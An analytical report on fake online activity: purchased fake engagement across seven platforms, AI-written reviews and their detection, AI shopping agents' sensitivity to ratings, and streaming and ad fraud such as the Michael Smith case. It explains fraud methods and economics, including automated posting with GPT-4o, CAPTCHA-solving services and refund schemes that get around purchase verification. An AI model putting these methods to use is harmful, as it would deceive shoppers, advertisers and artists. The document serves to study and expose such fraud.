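| 60% | 99% | 35.6% |

A detector with a specificity of 78% would flag 22% of accounts even if all of them were genuine. If the detector instead rarely flags real people but misses many fakes, 22% would underestimate the share of fake accounts.

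Cyabra's analysts checked the behavioural findings by hand, which should have removed some errors. They compared data from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025 and concluded that older fake accounts mostly interacted with one another, while newer ones place AI-written comments under posts by journalists and influencers, matching the language and tone of the conversation. If so, detectors that look for dense clusters of fake accounts probably catch a smaller share of them than before.

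The profiles came from one heated argument about Russia, where one would expect more fake accounts than in discussions of less contentious topics. The 22% would therefore not be a reliable estimate for Poland or for social media generally, even if the detector were perfect.

### Buying fake engagement

In the main part of the study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement and watched what happened to it, so they did not need a detector to know it was fake. They did the work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that has run such experiments since 2019.

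Between September and November 2025, the researchers opened 28 fake accounts, four on each of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. They published 126 non-political posts and ordered standard packages of engagement from ten sellers. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers traced this activity to 30,011 accounts.

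It isn't clear how much the buyers paid. The main text gives €252 for these purchases, but the summary gives the same amount for a separate advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. Investigators who traced the payments put the total at about $230, or roughly €200. If the purchases outside the advertising test cost €252, each like, view, comment or share cost about a quarter of a euro cent on average.

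The researchers checked the accounts after five weeks and monitored the engagement for four weeks. The 2024 account figures come from the previous round, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), which monitored accounts for four weeks.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement remaining, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 70% |
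| X | 50% | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% | 83% |

The 2026 publication gives two figures for the engagement remaining on TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. This report uses 83.13% because the text ranks TikTok behind Facebook and VKontakte, and at 68.13% TikTok would have ranked ahead of both.

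### Did platforms really improve?

On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025. The researchers compare this with 13% in 2024, but Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk originally reported 15%, which is the correct average for the six platforms tested that year. Dividing the sum of their removal rates by seven gives 13%, so the later calculation may have counted Bluesky, which the 2024 round didn't include, as zero.

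Much of the increase came from VKontakte, which went from 2% to 96%. The average for the five platforms other than VKontakte and Bluesky rose from 18% to 40%. That is still a large improvement, but platforms had an extra week in 2025. The researchers also used ten sellers instead of six, and some sellers' accounts may be easier to catch than others'.

Platforms can remove a fake account but leave its engagement in place. VKontakte deleted almost all of the fake accounts but left 70% of their activity. Bluesky removed more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Anyone viewing those posts would still have seen inflated counts, so customers kept most or all of the engagement they had bought.

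Sellers completed about 76.5% of the ordered engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. The researchers treat slower delivery as a sign of better detection, since platforms may remove some engagement as it arrives. Sellers may also have learned to spread out deliveries to make the engagement look more natural.

All of these results come from small orders. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suggested that platforms had overlooked the 2024 experiment because it was small. An order of a million likes for one post might be easier to notice, but a buyer could split it among many posts and sellers.

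### Reporting, registration and advertising

After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. Five days later, Facebook had removed the highest share, nearly a quarter of the accounts reported to it, while X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed most of their fake accounts, so the ones left to report were probably the hardest to identify, and the low rates do not show that these platforms ignored reports.

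TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the findings. It removed the fake engagement from a sample of posts the researchers sent it, but similar activity remained on posts they had not sent.

The researchers also tried to register accounts automatically. Their software completed registration on TikTok and YouTube without facing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. X and Instagram usually required one, but an outside service could solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. VKontakte accepted registrations only through its mobile app, so the researchers could not automate them.

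In the advertising test, the researchers ran advertisements through purchased accounts and received 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. These views may have been genuine, because the platforms showed the advertisements to their ordinary audiences. The researchers then bought comments on the advertisements. After three days, Instagram had more than three times the number ordered, X had about 25%, YouTube had about 21%, and Facebook had less than 1%. TikTok blocked all the bought comments, although it was weak against fake accounts on ordinary posts.

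### Automated posting

The researchers tested whether AI could handle a campaign's posting by writing prompts in a spreadsheet and connecting it to commercial software. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each post. An image service drew the same invented character every time, and another tool could turn the picture into a short video. The software then published the post through the fake accounts and recorded the result.

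After the initial set-up, the system published on all seven platforms without further human input. For €10, the researchers could have generated hundreds of videos or thousands of images. The test did not depend on the most advanced AI available, since it used GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old.

The experiment tested publishing, which is easier than conversation. The system did not have to answer sceptical strangers or change its plan when a post failed. The researchers also found no consistent difference between AI-generated and handmade posts. Bought engagement reached the AI-generated posts faster on X and Instagram, but the handmade ones faster on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte.

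### Following the money and the accounts

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, a government body that investigates suspicious payments, tried to trace ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers and succeeded with four. The other six entered payment services that pool many customers' money, which made them impossible to follow using public records.

The four traceable addresses had received about $433,000. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received $265,261 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025. Another, labelled as British, received $123,714 in 1,307 payments. At the experiment's average price, the first seller's income would buy roughly 90 million likes, views, comments and shares.

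The sellers' true income may be much higher, since each could use other addresses and currencies. But some of the money may have paid for other services, and the number of payments does not show how many customers there were. For example, most of the Russian seller's money came through a payment service that may have combined several orders.

The researchers found that the 30,011 accounts had otherwise promoted mostly commercial material or cryptocurrency scams, but some amplified political posts, and praise for China's military had become more common. Hundreds of the Facebook accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources. Fake accounts may follow popular pages just to look normal, so this does not establish that anyone in China paid these accounts.

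### Do platforms tolerate fake accounts for money?

Critics often accuse platforms of keeping fake accounts to inflate revenue. Platforms do have a financial incentive to keep them, because a larger apparent audience can impress investors and advertisers, and scammers with fake accounts may buy ads themselves.

The strongest evidence concerns scam advertising. Reuters obtained internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. PPC Land cites a New York Times report that advertisers could receive 8 to 32 strikes for financial fraud before Meta banned them. But these findings are about customers who pay Meta directly, and an account used to sell fake likes may bring in no advertising money.

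According to VAB, Meta also stopped giving investors estimates of false and duplicate accounts in its US regulatory filings in 2023. Meta still publishes the fake-account estimates for Facebook elsewhere. VAB also has an interest here, because its members sell video advertising that competes with Meta's.

Meta replies that scams "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem", on which its business depends. It reported in December 2025 that it had removed 134 million scam ads that year and that user reports of such ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Advertisers would pay less if they thought that many viewers were fake or that scams surrounded their ads. But a company with a long-term interest in removing fraud can still hesitate to give up this quarter's revenue.

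The NATO centre's experiment suggests that revenue alone does not explain how much fake activity platforms remove. X and TikTok both sell advertising, yet X removed 82% of the fake accounts and TikTok 4%. Facebook and Instagram have the same owner but removed 39% and 22%. Bluesky had no way to buy advertisements, yet it removed none of the fake engagement. It is also a much smaller company, so it may have lacked the staff or tools to remove more.

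Platforms also hold back because they don't want to ban real customers. PPC Land reports that Meta requires 95% certainty before it bans an advertiser, so one who is 90% likely to be a fraudster can keep advertising. The high threshold protects both honest businesses and Meta's income, and we can't tell from the rule alone which Meta cares about more.

TikTok told the researchers that changes in manipulation reflect wider market forces and attackers' evolving methods, and that its priority is to defend against them in real time. TikTok removed the engagement that the researchers reported, which shows that it could act once someone had identified the posts. It is less clear whether TikTok could have found the other posts at a reasonable cost, or had decided that the search was not worth the money.

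## What do AI-written reviews do to ratings and purchases?

A star rating is usually an average, so it's easy to calculate what fake reviews do to it. Suppose 40 customers have honestly reviewed a kettle, giving it an average of 3.6 stars, and the seller adds 20 invented five-star reviews. The new average is

(40 × 3.6 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 4.07

The kettle's rating has risen from 3.6 to 4.07, so shoppers who filter for "4 stars and up" will now see it. Ranking by rating amplifies the effect. Suppose nine rival kettles are rated 3.5, 3.7, 3.8 and so on up to 4.4. The kettle then moves from ninth to fifth out of ten. If a phone screen shows five products, the kettle now appears there in place of an honest rival rated 4.0. If the shop also ranks products by sales, the extra purchases raise the kettle's position further.

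It takes far fewer fake reviews to damage a good rating than to earn one. Suppose two kettles have 40 reviews each, one averaging 4.0 stars and the other 4.5. The seller of the lower-rated kettle would need 40 fake five-star reviews to match the other's rating, but could close the gap with just seven fake one-star reviews of the higher-rated kettle. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes scammers who post fake one-star reviews on Google Maps and demand payment to remove them.

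### Can anyone tell which reviews are AI-written?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write another 25, asking for a relaxed tone and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They showed all 50 to 288 British adults, who correctly judged whether a review was real or generated 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. The participants recognised 36% of the generated reviews and 66% of the real ones, and they were more confident than their accuracy justified.

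They were also more likely to call a review fake the higher its star rating, whether or not it was fake. This helped them catch generated praise but made them doubt real praise and believe generated complaints. Readers may therefore put the most trust in the fake reviews that do the most damage to a good rating.

Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 36% and 50%. On average they detected 9% of the generated reviews, and Grok-3 classified every review as real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fake reviews, identified one as fake in only 1 of 75 attempts. The experiment used only 50 reviews and one generating model, and AI systems have improved a great deal since early 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

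A detector trained to spot AI-written reviews can do far better. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) had six language models write about 79,000 reviews of local businesses, using 50 prompts and 117 tones. They then trained a smaller language model to tell these reviews from ones that people had posted on Google before 2018. On reviews it had not seen, the detector scored a nearly perfect 99.98% on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses AI-written reviews or flags human ones.

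The same detector scored only 41% on film reviews from another collection, 36% on news articles and 30% on Reddit posts. But it stayed above 99% on reviews by three language models it had not been trained on, including reviews of health apps, when Schäfer and colleagues used the same prompts as before. The detector had apparently learned to recognize the results of those prompts more than general features of AI writing.

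These results are compatible with the finding that people and chatbots do only about as well as chance. The detector had tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas Meng's participants had none and got no feedback. It could also pick up statistical differences readers would hardly notice, such as the generated reviews' more varied vocabulary. A platform is in a worse position than Schäfer's team, because sellers of fake reviews don't share their prompts and can change them whenever detection improves.

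Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether a review is honest, so platforms also look at who is posting. Amazon says its systems consider an account's links to other accounts, its sign-in activity and its review history.

### How many reviews are AI-written?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole web. The main review sites publish what they remove or block, but they count different things.

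| Platform and year | Fake or rule-breaking reviews | Suspected AI-written reviews | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million | 214,000 | 31.1 million |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | 4.5 million | Not stated | 61 million |
| Amazon, 2024 | More than 275 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yelp, 2025 | Not stated | Nearly 500,000 | About 22 million |
| Google Maps, 2025 | 292 million | Not stated | About 1.3 billion |

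Tripadvisor counted 8.7% of the reviews submitted in 2024 as fraudulent and removed 0.7% because AI had written them. The two groups can overlap. These are still the latest figures from Tripadvisor, which reports every two years. Becky Foley, the company's head of trust and safety, said that removing AI-written reviews helps users avoid a "sea of sameness", a complaint more about dull writing than about invented stays.

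Yelp filtered out suspected AI-written reviews amounting to about 2.3% of those it received in 2025, roughly three times Tripadvisor's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they are for different years, the companies use different detectors, and Yelp bans AI writing tools even for honest customers.

Google's total is the hardest to interpret because it includes reviews blocked or removed for policy breaches other than fakery. It is equal to 23% of the total in the table. Amazon says only that it blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025, which could be more or fewer than the year before.

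Most of the fraud that Tripadvisor catches doesn't depend on AI. According to PhocusWire (2025), 54% came from owners, staff and others praising a business they were connected with, and 39% from individual members who broke the fraud rules. Malicious reviews made up 4.8% and paid reviews 2.1%. Professional review sellers have more reason to avoid detection than owners and staff do, so they probably account for a larger share of the fakes that Tripadvisor misses than of those it catches.

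The trends are also unclear because, as with fake accounts, removals can rise without a rise in fakes. Tripadvisor's removals rose from 1.2 million in 2022 to 2 million in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024, yet PhocusWire reports that the company cited a 34% fall in attempts to post fakes. Trustpilot's removals in 2024 were 7.4% of the reviews posted, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne, and TechInformed reports that software made 90% of the removals automatically. BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility* (2026) reports 7.8 million removals for 2025, a rise of 73%.

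The British consumer group Which? bought fake reviews that passed Google's and Trustpilot's checks. One of the fake reviewers had also praised a business with a 4.9-star score on Trustpilot, and 91% of that business's five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot had already put a warning about misleading behaviour on the business's page but still showed the score.

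Most outside estimates cover fake reviews in general, not just AI-written ones. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that concluded that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. Companies that sell AI detectors publish estimates of AI writing, but they profit from alarm about it. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey of AI misuse, repeats a claim by one such company, Originality.ai, that AI-generated Google reviews rose by 3,333% between 2019 and 2025.

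A rise of 3,333% is a 34-fold increase, such as from 0.1% to 3.4% or from 1% to 34%. Very few people had access to a capable language model in 2019, so most of the reviews flagged for that year were probably written by humans and flagged by mistake. If the detector's error rate stayed the same, most of the later increase would be real AI writing, though much of it could come from honest customers who used AI to write their reviews.

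### Did better AI make ratings worse?

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for AI's effects without determining which reviews were AI-written. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. If people were using AI to fake reviews, reviews might change soon after those dates. The change should appear mainly among unverified reviews, because Trustpilot links verified ones to a confirmed transaction or experience.

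The researchers measured how ratings changed from the week before each date to the week after, and compared the change in unverified reviews with the change in verified reviews of the same companies. Anything that affected both kinds of review equally, such as a busy shopping week, would cancel out. After the OpenAI announcements, the share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points among unverified reviews relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The average rating dropped by 0.017 stars. If the shift applied evenly to all the unverified reviews in those ten weeks, about 1,900 more of them had one star than otherwise would have.

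Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses used AI to attack competitors more than to praise themselves. That would make sense, since a few one-star reviews can hurt a rival. But they acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may have caught more of the fake praise. Or unhappy customers may have tried out a new chatbot by having it write a truthful complaint.

The timing is also puzzling. The reviews averaged 33 words, which cost about a hundredth of a cent to generate at OpenAI's March 2023 prices. Later price cuts could hardly matter to someone faking reviews, and the researchers found that new models, not price cuts, drove the effect. But older models could already write a short complaint, so it isn't obvious why anyone would wait for a better one. The researchers found no significant change in the reviews' length or their similarity to one another.

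The design can't measure how many reviews AI wrote in total. A business that used AI at the same rate before and after an announcement would not affect the result, so the researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound. Their data also end in 2024, when far fewer people used AI agents that could post reviews by themselves.

### What do fake reviews do to sales?

The best evidence on sales comes from before AI was widely used to write reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, gave it five stars, and then got the money back from the seller. The researchers identified products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers and tracked those products' ratings, prices, advertising and sales ranks on Amazon.

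Ratings and review counts rose during these campaigns, but only for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This pattern suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products, which weakens the defense that fake reviews help good new products get noticed.

A seller who buys reviews might also cut prices or advertise more, so higher sales during a campaign wouldn't prove that the reviews caused them. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy that altered how much sellers gained from buying them. They concluded that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

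In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Jesper Akesson, Robert Hahn and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to measure how much fake reviews harm shoppers. They had 10,000 people in the UK browse an imitation of Amazon and choose one of five products at the same price. One product was poor, one was good and three were average. Participants who saw fake praise for the poor product were more likely to choose it. The researchers estimated that the fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents in value for every dollar they spent.

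The 12-cent loss applies to a shop where one in five products is bad and has fake reviews. The average loss across all online shopping is lower if such products are rarer or if shoppers can return them. In the same experiment, a short lesson about fake reviews reduced the harm by 44%. Teaching people to look for clumsy or repetitive wording would probably help less now.

AI lowers the cost of writing fake reviews, so it should matter most where writing was a large part of the total cost. Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook were already giving away a product for each review, so getting the text for free would have saved them little. Fakers save proportionally more on a site where anyone with an account can review any business.

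### How do AI shopping assistants respond to ratings?

Some people now ask an AI agent to choose products for them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what influences these agents. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels of the eight products on each page, and asked three models to pick something suitable for a typical person.

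Small differences in rating had a large effect on which products the AI agents chose. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, an extra 0.1 stars raised that chance to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% with GPT-4.1. The agents also preferred products with more reviews. With GPT-4.1, a seller could raise the price by 67% without losing sales if the product had 0.1 more stars, or by 37% if it had twice as many reviews.

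The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to these results, which makes it possible to estimate what would happen to the kettle. If *p* is a product's original chance of selection and its rating rises by *d* stars, the new chance is

**p × e^(bd) / (1 − p + p × e^(bd))**

where *b* measures how strongly the agent responds to ratings. The estimates of *b* were 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3 for GPT-4.1. The 20 fake reviews added 0.47 stars, which would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 52%, 58% and 84%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Allouah and colleagues kept their changes to ratings modest and the formula may not hold for such a big jump.

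A "Sponsored" tag also made the agents slightly less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag raised a 10% chance of being chosen to between 20% and 43%. If agents avoid advertised products but favor highly rated ones, sellers have a reason to move money from advertisements to fake reviews. If a shop awards its recommendation tags partly on the basis of ratings, fake reviews would both raise a product's rating and help it earn a tag.

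However, the agents didn't always choose the highest-rated product. When the researchers made all eight products identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose one of the others 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 15% of the time.

Allouah and colleagues did not plant any fake reviews, and their agents saw only average ratings and review counts, not the text. The experiment shows how agents respond to inflated numbers they cannot check. An agent with more information could read every review and notice, for example, that 91% of the five-star ratings came from first-time reviewers, which few human shoppers would check. But the chatbots in Meng's experiment were worse than people at spotting generated text, so an agent would do better to look at reviewers' histories than at their prose.

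Businesses already see reviews as a way to reach AI systems. According to BriefGlance, Trustpilot launched tools in April 2026 to help brands become more visible in AI-driven search.

### Does checking purchases help?

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mechanised fraud unless they can verify purchases. Verification has the advantage of not depending on the review's text, and a language model can't produce a sales record by itself.

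Sellers in the Facebook groups get around the check by having reviewers buy the product and refunding them through a separate payment service, so the shop can't see the refund. The review gets a "verified purchase" label, and the purchase counts as a sale, which can improve the product's rank.

Verification still makes fakes much more expensive. Suppose the kettle sells for $30, costs $10 to make and deliver, and the shop keeps a fee of $4.50. For each fake review, the seller receives $25.50 from the shop, sends $30 back to the reviewer and gives away a $10 kettle, for a loss of $14.50. Twenty reviews cost $290, while generating their text costs less than a cent. But each genuine sale earns $15.50 in profit, so the campaign pays for itself if the higher rating leads to 19 extra sales. Verification would deter a seller who expects fewer extra sales than that, but not one competing for the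 top of a popular category.

Attacking competitors also becomes more expensive. A rival who wants to post seven verified one-star reviews has to buy seven kettles for $210, and can't expect the victim to refund the money in exchange for bad reviews. The expense is a serious obstacle to attacking hundreds of businesses, but a small one for a company with a single important competitor.

Relying only on verified reviews would make most companies look better than they deserve. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews rated the same companies about one star lower than verified ones, even before the OpenAI announcements. Lerman and colleagues note that businesses may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, and that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous. Discarding every unverified review would remove some fake attacks, but also many honest complaints.

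Verification is also harder where the review site doesn't handle the sale. Amazon has a record of who bought a kettle, but Yelp and Google Maps usually can't tell who ate at a café. They could ask for a receipt, but many honest customers wouldn't bother to upload one, and image generators can now produce convincing fake receipts.

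## What happens to markets that pay by the view, stream or click?

Fake streams, views and clicks can earn money directly, while fake reviews earn a seller money only when somebody buys the product. Music services divide money according to how often accounts play each song, and many websites earn money for each view or click on an advertisement. In these markets, whoever produces a false count receives money for it, and who loses that money depends on where it came from.

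A typical music service puts a fixed share of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides the pool in proportion to streams, a rule known as "pro-rata". Suppose one month's pool is $1,000,000 and real listeners play 250 million songs, so each stream earns 0.4 cents. Someone then adds 5 million fake streams. Their share of the pool is

5 million / (250 million + 5 million) = 1.96%

or about $19,600. Every honest rights holder loses the same 1.96%. A band with 250,000 streams gets about $980 instead of $1,000, and would probably never notice, because its own stream count is unchanged. The service pays out $1,000,000 either way, so it loses nothing directly.

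### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties for fake streams from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts under invented names. He chose family plans, which cost less per user, and paid with debit cards in the names of fictitious employees. He used rented cloud computers to run many accounts at once in browser tabs, and small programs to keep the songs playing.

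In October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of what his bots could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, those 661,440 daily streams would bring in $1.2 million a year. Each bot would start a new song about every two minutes and sixteen seconds, day and night, and earn about $95 a month.

Millions of plays for an unknown song would have looked suspicious, so Smith had to spread the streams across many songs. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", he wrote in 2018. His own catalogue was too small, and he still didn't have enough songs after using a music publicist's catalogue and trying to sell fake streams to other musicians. He then made a deal with the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week in return for the greater of $2,000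 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the songs titles such as "Zygotes" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball".

AI therefore mainly supplied the songs. Ordinary automation streamed them, and they hardly had to be good. In February 2024, Smith boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. Across 200,000 songs, that averages 20,000 streams per song, or about 11 a day. The bots had also become more productive, generating 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

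Companies suspected Smith early on. In March 2018, a distributor, which delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, warned him about one song. That October, after several services reported abuse, it told him it would remove all his releases. In 2019, a streaming platform concluded that he had committed fraud. Smith denied everything, and the scheme lasted another five years.

A North Carolina man accused of streaming fraud pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had sought nearly four years. The indictment alleged that he took more than $10 million, but he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, as The Music Network reported. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence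 for streaming fraudster*, describes the case as the first US conviction for streaming fraud, although someone had already been convicted in Denmark.

Smith's lawyers claimed that the scheme had little effect on any artist or songwriter, which prosecutors disputed. Worldwide streaming revenue passed $20 billion in 2024 (McEvoy, 2025, *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*). Smith's $8 million averages about $1.2 million a year, or 0.006% of that revenue. If the loss fell evenly, a musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming lost about 60 cents a year. So the lawyers were roughly right about individual musicians, but a thousand operators of Smith's size would take 6% of every musician's streaming income.

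### What Deezer counts

According to platform-wide figures from Deezer, a French streaming service, tracks made entirely by AI have quickly become a large share of the new music it receives.

| Month | AI share of new tracks | AI tracks per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10% | – |
| April 2025 | 18% | About 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 39% | About 60,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

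The first figure comes from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), the second from McEvoy, and the others from Deezer (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In October 2026 Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of Deezer's streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, depending on the month. The 85% refers to streams, not tracks, so it doesn't support The Next Web's headline that most of the AI music is fraud. Many of the tracks may have no listeners, human or automated.

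Deezer's policy probably raises the fraudulent share of streams on AI tracks. The service keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few real listeners come across them, while bots play whatever their operators choose. On a service that recommended AI music freely, the fraudulent share could be much lower even with the same number of bots.

Deezer's software detects AI-generated tracks by looking for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave in the audio. Deezer reports that the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones.

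Deezer examines the listener's account to decide whether a stream is fraudulent. Deezer (2023) describes a machine-learning system that looks for fake accounts, payment fraud and attempts to manipulate royalty payments. The company gives no error rates, so the 85% is harder to check than the number of AI tracks. Deezer also sells its AI-music detector to other companies, so it benefits from concern about AI music.

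Most of the fraud that Deezer detects doesn't involve fully AI-generated music. If AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams would make up 2.55% of all streams. Deezer judged 8% of its streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, so AI tracks accounted for at most about a third of the fraud it detected. The overall rate was already about 7% in 2022, before AI uploads surged. Either AI music has mostly given existing fraudsters new songs to play, or it has helped them hide streams that Deezer doesn't catch.

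These figures also cast doubt on a common estimate that the industry loses at least a billion dollars a year. Morgan Hayduk, co-head of the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, gave McEvoy that estimate in response to Deezer's finding that 18% of uploads were AI-generated. He valued each percentage point of market share at a couple of hundred million dollars. But uploads are not market share, and AI tracks get at most 3% of Deezer's streams. Fraud of all kinds could cost a billion dollars if 5% of streams were fake and services paid for them, but Deezer doesn't pay for the ones it catches. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate of $300 million a year.

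### Making fake streams unprofitable

Smith's bots were profitable because each could take far more out of the royalty pool than its subscription paid in. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, $7 of which goes to the pool, and the average subscriber plays 700 songs a month. Each stream then earns 1 cent. If a bot costs $11 a month, including its subscription, it breaks even at 1,100 streams, which it would reach on the second day at Smith's pace.

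Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, works out the general condition. For an artist with almost no real audience, it comes to

**break-even streams per bot = average streams per subscriber × cost of a bot / royalties from one subscription**

which here is 700 × 11 / 7 = 1,100. Only streams that the service fails to catch count towards it. The threshold is higher for popular artists, because fake streams also lower the value of their real ones.

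Withholding royalties on fake streams can make fraud unprofitable even when detection is imperfect. A bot that plays 636 songs a day makes 19,080 streams in a 30-day month. If the service excludes 95% of them, the remaining 954 earn $9.54, which is less than the bot costs. Removing fake streams from the total also returns the withheld royalties to honest artists. Apple's *Measuring Impact* describes similar adjustments to royalties at Apple Music.

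Deezer also limits the royalties one account can generate by paying a much lower rate after a user's first 1,000 streams. In the example, the first 1,000 streams bring in $10, so the bot would have to make its profit from the lower-paid streams that follow.

A more fundamental change, known as "user-centric" payment, is to divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber plays. A bot can then return at most $7 of its $10 subscription to its owner, however many songs it plays. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this rule makes it unprofitable to create fake users with paid subscriptions, while pro-rata payment does not. They also show that finding suspicious activity under pro-rata is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although services can still catch ordinary bots. Under user-centric payment, someone who hijacks a subscriber's account can still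 profit because they pay no subscription fee.

Yu defends pro-rata by arguing that fake streams can't grow without limit, because each one makes the next less valuable until buying more is no longer profitable. But with the numbers above and no detection, Yu's formula allows up to 45 fake streams for every real one. If the service caught all but 1,500 of each bot's monthly streams, the limit would fall to one fake stream per real one. This limit therefore makes pro-rata robust only when detection already works fairly well.

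Under rules Spotify announced in late 2023, a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past year earns no royalties, and Spotify charges for fraudulent streams (*New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, 2025). Yu argues that a modest threshold either fails to deter cheats or makes everyone worse off, because cheats buy extra streams to qualify. But this overlooks that someone with 5 million fake streams can spread them over at most 5,000 songs that earn royalties, which makes each song a little easier to notice. Smith's songs, at perhaps 20,000 streams each over several years, could still have qualified, while an honest musician's song with 800 streams would not.

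### Invalid traffic in advertising

Advertisers often pay websites, through a chain of intermediaries, for each thousand views of an ad or for each click. A fraudster can set up a website, send bots to it and collect the advertisers' money. The term "invalid traffic" covers these visits as well as harmless ones, such as a search engine's program reading the page.

Suppose an advertiser pays $5 per thousand views and 10% of the views are fake. If it doesn't know, it pays $5.56 per thousand genuine views and bears the loss. Once advertisers expect 10% of views to be fake, they will offer only $4.50, and honest websites bear the loss instead. Intermediaries that charge a percentage earn money on fake views too, unless they have to refund it.

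Estimates of the money lost to ad fraud vary widely, even for a single scheme. Aleksandr Zhukov received ten years in prison after a jury convicted him in 2021 of a fraud that took more than $7 million from American advertisers, publishers and platforms, according to the US Department of Justice. He used rented servers to simulate people watching video ads. White Ops, the security company that exposed the operation in 2016, had estimated that the scheme made $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, it would have made $7 million in about two days. White Ops multiplied a count of fake views by a typical advertising price, whereas prosecutors needed evidence of payments.

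Industry-wide estimates have the same problem. Some include harmless crawlers and views that filters removed before anyone paid, while others include only the money advertisers lost. Many also come from companies that sell fraud protection.

### When an AI agent visits for a customer

AI agents make it harder to treat automated visits as worthless, because an agent may be visiting a site for a real customer. If someone asks an agent to find a good kettle, it may load ten shops' pages in a few seconds.

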